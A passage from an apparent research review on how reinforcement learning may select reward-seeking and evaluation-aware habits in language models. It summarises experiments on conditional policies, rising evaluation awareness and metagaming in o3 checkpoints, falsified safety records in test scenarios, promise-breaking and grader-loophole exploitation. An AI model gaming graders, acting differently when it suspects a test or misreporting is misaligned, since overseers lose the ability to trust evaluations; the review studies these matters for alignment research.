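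Generality also doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from useful skills. One reader noted that arithmetic transfers to many tasks without involving any thought about a grader, and someone guessed in reply that most abstract reasoning skills do too. The mathematics would be the same if "reward-seeking" meant "checking each step", so it supports the claim that varied training favours general strategies but doesn't predict which general strategy wins. Predicting that would require measuring each strategy's starting share, skill and transfer. Another reader thought narrower motives might make the best methods for a task easier to find, which would give local strategies higher learnability.

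Another objection is that sorting attempts into only two classes groups together quite different motives. For example, a system rewarded according to a user's heart rate, sleep and step count might tamper with the reward signal, force the user to exercise, or offer helpful advice. *Physics of RL* replies that its model is meant to separate merely taking actions that earn reward from reasoning about the grading process in order to earn it, not good outcomes from bad ones, so a system that gives helpful advice could still be a reward-seeker.

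That answer is consistent, but it makes the size of the class a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Redwood Research distinguishes systems that seek reward for a whole episode from those that seek it for each single action. When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, as is standard for language models, both behave identically in training. After training, systems that seek reward for each action might be less dangerous, because they have less reason to coordinate their actions over a long plan. A model that seeks influence after deployment might give up reward to keep that influence, which would make it harder to detect. Any equation meant to predict behaviour after training would need a separate share for each of these motives.

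### One general habit or several conditional ones

A model could also learn a *conditional policy*, which behaves differently on different kinds of task. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, a conceptual post, argues that training favours one general mechanism if the tasks share a lot of useful structure, and conditional policies if they share little and the model can easily tell them apart. If the tasks share little and the model can't tell them apart, each phase of training partly overwrites the last, which the post calls *strategy churn*.

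This classification assumes that training alternates between kinds of task. One commenter pointed out that a model trained on one kind and then permanently on another would never need to learn when to switch. The commenter also described experiments in which transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. The transformers memorised the training tasks when there were few of them, but learned a general method that also worked on new tasks when there were many. When the set of tasks changed during training, slower changes made churn more likely. These experiments are the closest evidence for a critical number of tasks, but they concern regression, not reward-seeking.

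### Selecting between invented characters

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models that contain several conditional policies from the start. They regard the selection they observed as a special case of the behavioral selection model. In the basic experiment, they labelled each of 375 multiple-choice science questions "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on answers from two invented characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the opposite. Each answer begins with the character's name, so the researchers could measure each character's share of the answers by counting names.

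After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then applied GRPO to questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers. The share of answers given as Alice rose to nearly 100%. On the same questions, accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. Training on label B had the opposite effect.

Alice's share doubled, but accuracy under label A fell short of the doubling one would expect. The researchers traced the shortfall to their evaluation method, which always took the most probable token and so exaggerated small imbalances in the initial mixture. With ordinary sampling, accuracy rose from 30% to 60% in preliminary runs.

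They also varied the design. In all but the last row of the table, the policies still identify themselves by name.

| Version | Accuracy on trained tasks | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |
| Wrong answers instead of refusals | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| Two different benchmarks instead of labels | 17% → 34% | 37% → 0% |
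| Policies that differ in the language of their reasoning | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

The last version is the most informative because it replaces the names with something closer to a real strategy. One policy reasons in English and answers correctly under label A, while the other reasons in Chinese and answers correctly under label B. The reward covered only final answers under label B, yet Chinese reasoning rose from 42% to 97% under that label and from 40% to 95% under label A. The transfer coefficient, which is the change in log-odds under label A divided by the change under label B, is about 0.9. This is a rough estimate from three runs, and transfer between identical questions with different labels is probably unusually high.

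A larger experiment shows how adding tasks can narrow the choice of strategy. It uses six labels, A to F, and 20 policies. Each policy answers under a different set of three labels and refuses under the other three. Training on A alone would leave ten policies tied for the highest reward, and training on A and D would leave four. Training on A, D and F leaves only one. The researchers ran only this three-label version, and the share of the one remaining policy rose to nearly 100%. Accuracy rose to about 60% under the three trained labels and fell to zero under the others.

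Broad training thus selected the policy that covered all the training tasks, but that policy wasn't general, because it answered only under labels A, D and F. None of the 20 policies answered under all six labels. If one had, it would have tied with the selected policy, and the starting shares could have determined which of the two prevailed. Adding training tasks can rule out only strategies that fail on those tasks.

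Another experiment replaced the labels with years and trained on the years in order. Each of three policies answered questions up to its own cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. The 2024 policy made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, the 2025 policy 15% and the 2026 policy 5%. Reinforcement learning on questions from 2025 raised the 2025 policy's share to 81%, and further training on questions from 2026 raised the 2026 policy's share to 96%. Accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero because none of the policies answered them.

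The 2025 and 2026 policies earn equal reward on questions from 2025. Their ratio was about three to one before training and at least 81 to 19, or more than four to one, afterwards. This fits policy gradient, which tends to widen such ratios, better than the replicator equation, which keeps them constant. But the shares after fine-tuning only approximately matched the data, and the researchers didn't fit either equation to the results.

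These experiments show that training can improve performance on the rewarded tasks by selecting a policy that fails on other tasks. They don't show how often this happens in practice, because Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built in every policy and, in most versions, named it. They relaxed these artificial features one at a time but found it hard to relax them all together. None of the policies involved reasoning about a grader, and the researchers didn't vary the number of tasks while holding each policy's starting share fixed.

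### Reasoning about evaluation in larger models

Evidence from larger models concerns more natural behaviour but reveals less about its cause. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), a study with OpenAI, compared an early and a late checkpoint from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. *Evaluation awareness*, which here means that the model's written reasoning states that the task is a test, rose from 2.0% of samples at the early checkpoint to 20.6% at the late one.

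Reasoning about tests clearly became more common, but the comparison doesn't show why. It may have earned extra reward in training. It may also have spread because it resembles another rewarded habit, such as looking for hidden requirements, or because the model got better at recognising tests. A replicator equation can reproduce the rise in the odds, a factor of about 13, with any constant advantage if the time scale is chosen to match. To test whether the reasoning earned extra reward, researchers would need to compare the reward of attempts with and without it at several points in training. To test whether training on many tasks favoured it, they would also need runs with different numbers of tasks.

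*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a follow-up from OpenAI, narrows the possibilities a little. It reports that the run didn't train on alignment tests, where the increase appeared. On capability tests, the model never described the task as an alignment test at either checkpoint. However, a broader category, called *metagaming* in the paper, became more common on both kinds of test. It covers any reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario, such as wondering whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its code.

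In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify safety records, metagaming became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In another scenario, the model learns that its score will affect whether it is deployed. Several measures of evaluation awareness rose over training when a high score would block deployment, but not when a low score would. Both findings are consistent with a general habit that transfers between tasks, but they don't show that the habit earned more reward.

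A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect measure of how often it relies on the habit. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3 model, metagaming in the falsification scenario fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether the model had acquired better reasons or had stopped writing down the old ones.

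*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) avoids this problem by defining reward-seeking as the causal effect of a model's beliefs about the grader on what it does. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward a compact way of writing Python loops, while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the first copy then uses the compact form in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the *grader gap* is 50 percentage points.

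Højmark and colleagues applied this method to several checkpoints from o3's capability training, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the gap stayed smaller and changed less. The late checkpoint was also much more likely to break a promise to a supervisor if it believed that graders rewarded finishing the task regardless of the consequences.

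The researchers checked the method on gpt-oss-120b, which Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in graders. That training raised the grader gap from 33 to 86 points. This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a large model more reward-seeking. We can't use it to test the effect of task diversity, because the checkpoints come from one run and differ in how much training they have had, not in how many tasks they trained on.

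Cheating the grader is a less direct sign of reward-seeking. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased how often models exploited loopholes in their instructions. But a model can do this by habit. Højmark and colleagues point out that it might learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" without thinking about what the grader rewards. Conversely, a reward-seeker may behave well when it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

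### Changing the starting point

If starting shares determine which of several equally rewarded motives prevails, developers might be able to influence the result by changing those shares before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests one way to do this, *midtraining*, which is an additional stage of training on text between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another copy on the same number of documents about AI systems that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

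The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, but it was smaller than in earlier work. In conversations, the two midtrained models usually scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the model without midtraining. On tests that required a series of actions, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. Reinforcement learning affected the results on these less similar tests more than the choice of documents did.

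This is evidence against a simple version of the starting-share argument, in which stories about good behaviour are enough to determine a model's later motives. The researchers didn't measure the share of any motive before or after reinforcement learning, so this isn't a direct test of the equations. Training on stories about a helpful AI system may hardly change how often a model reasons helpfully in a programming task. Other documents, or direct demonstrations of good reasoning, could have a larger effect.

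Later training can also bring back behaviour that safety training has reduced. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, reasoning about rewards increased when researchers gave models more capability training after safety training, though they hadn't studied this in depth.

### Varying the number of tasks

*Physics of RL* proposes extending its single-task experiment to many tasks. Once reward-seeking has a known skill advantage, researchers would fine-tune copies of a language model to start with different shares of reward-seeking, such as 10%, 1% and 0.1%. This fine-tuning makes a short run practical, since reward-seeking might otherwise be too rare to appear in it.

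The single-task runs would show how fast the share and the skills change. After each run, the researchers would also test the model on the other tasks. They would calculate a transfer coefficient for the habit by dividing its change in log-odds on an untrained task by its change on the trained one, as in the example with Chinese reasoning. They would need a separate transfer estimate for local skill, because the predicted effect of diversity depends on the difference between the two.

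With those numbers, the researchers could calculate the critical number of tasks before training on several tasks at once. They would then train on random subsets of different sizes, giving each task the same number of attempts, and repeat each size several times because chance in early samples can change the outcome. If the model is right, reward-seeking should prevail from lower starting shares when the subsets are larger. Plotting the critical number against the starting share would also help show whether training follows gradient ascent, which predicts a straight line, or the replicator equation, which predicts a flatter curve.

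A useful control would repeat the experiment with a harmless general habit, such as checking each calculation, with the same starting share, skill gap and transfer as reward-seeking. The equations predict the same critical number of tasks for both. If reward-seeking spread at a much lower number, something specific to reasoning about graders would have to explain the difference.
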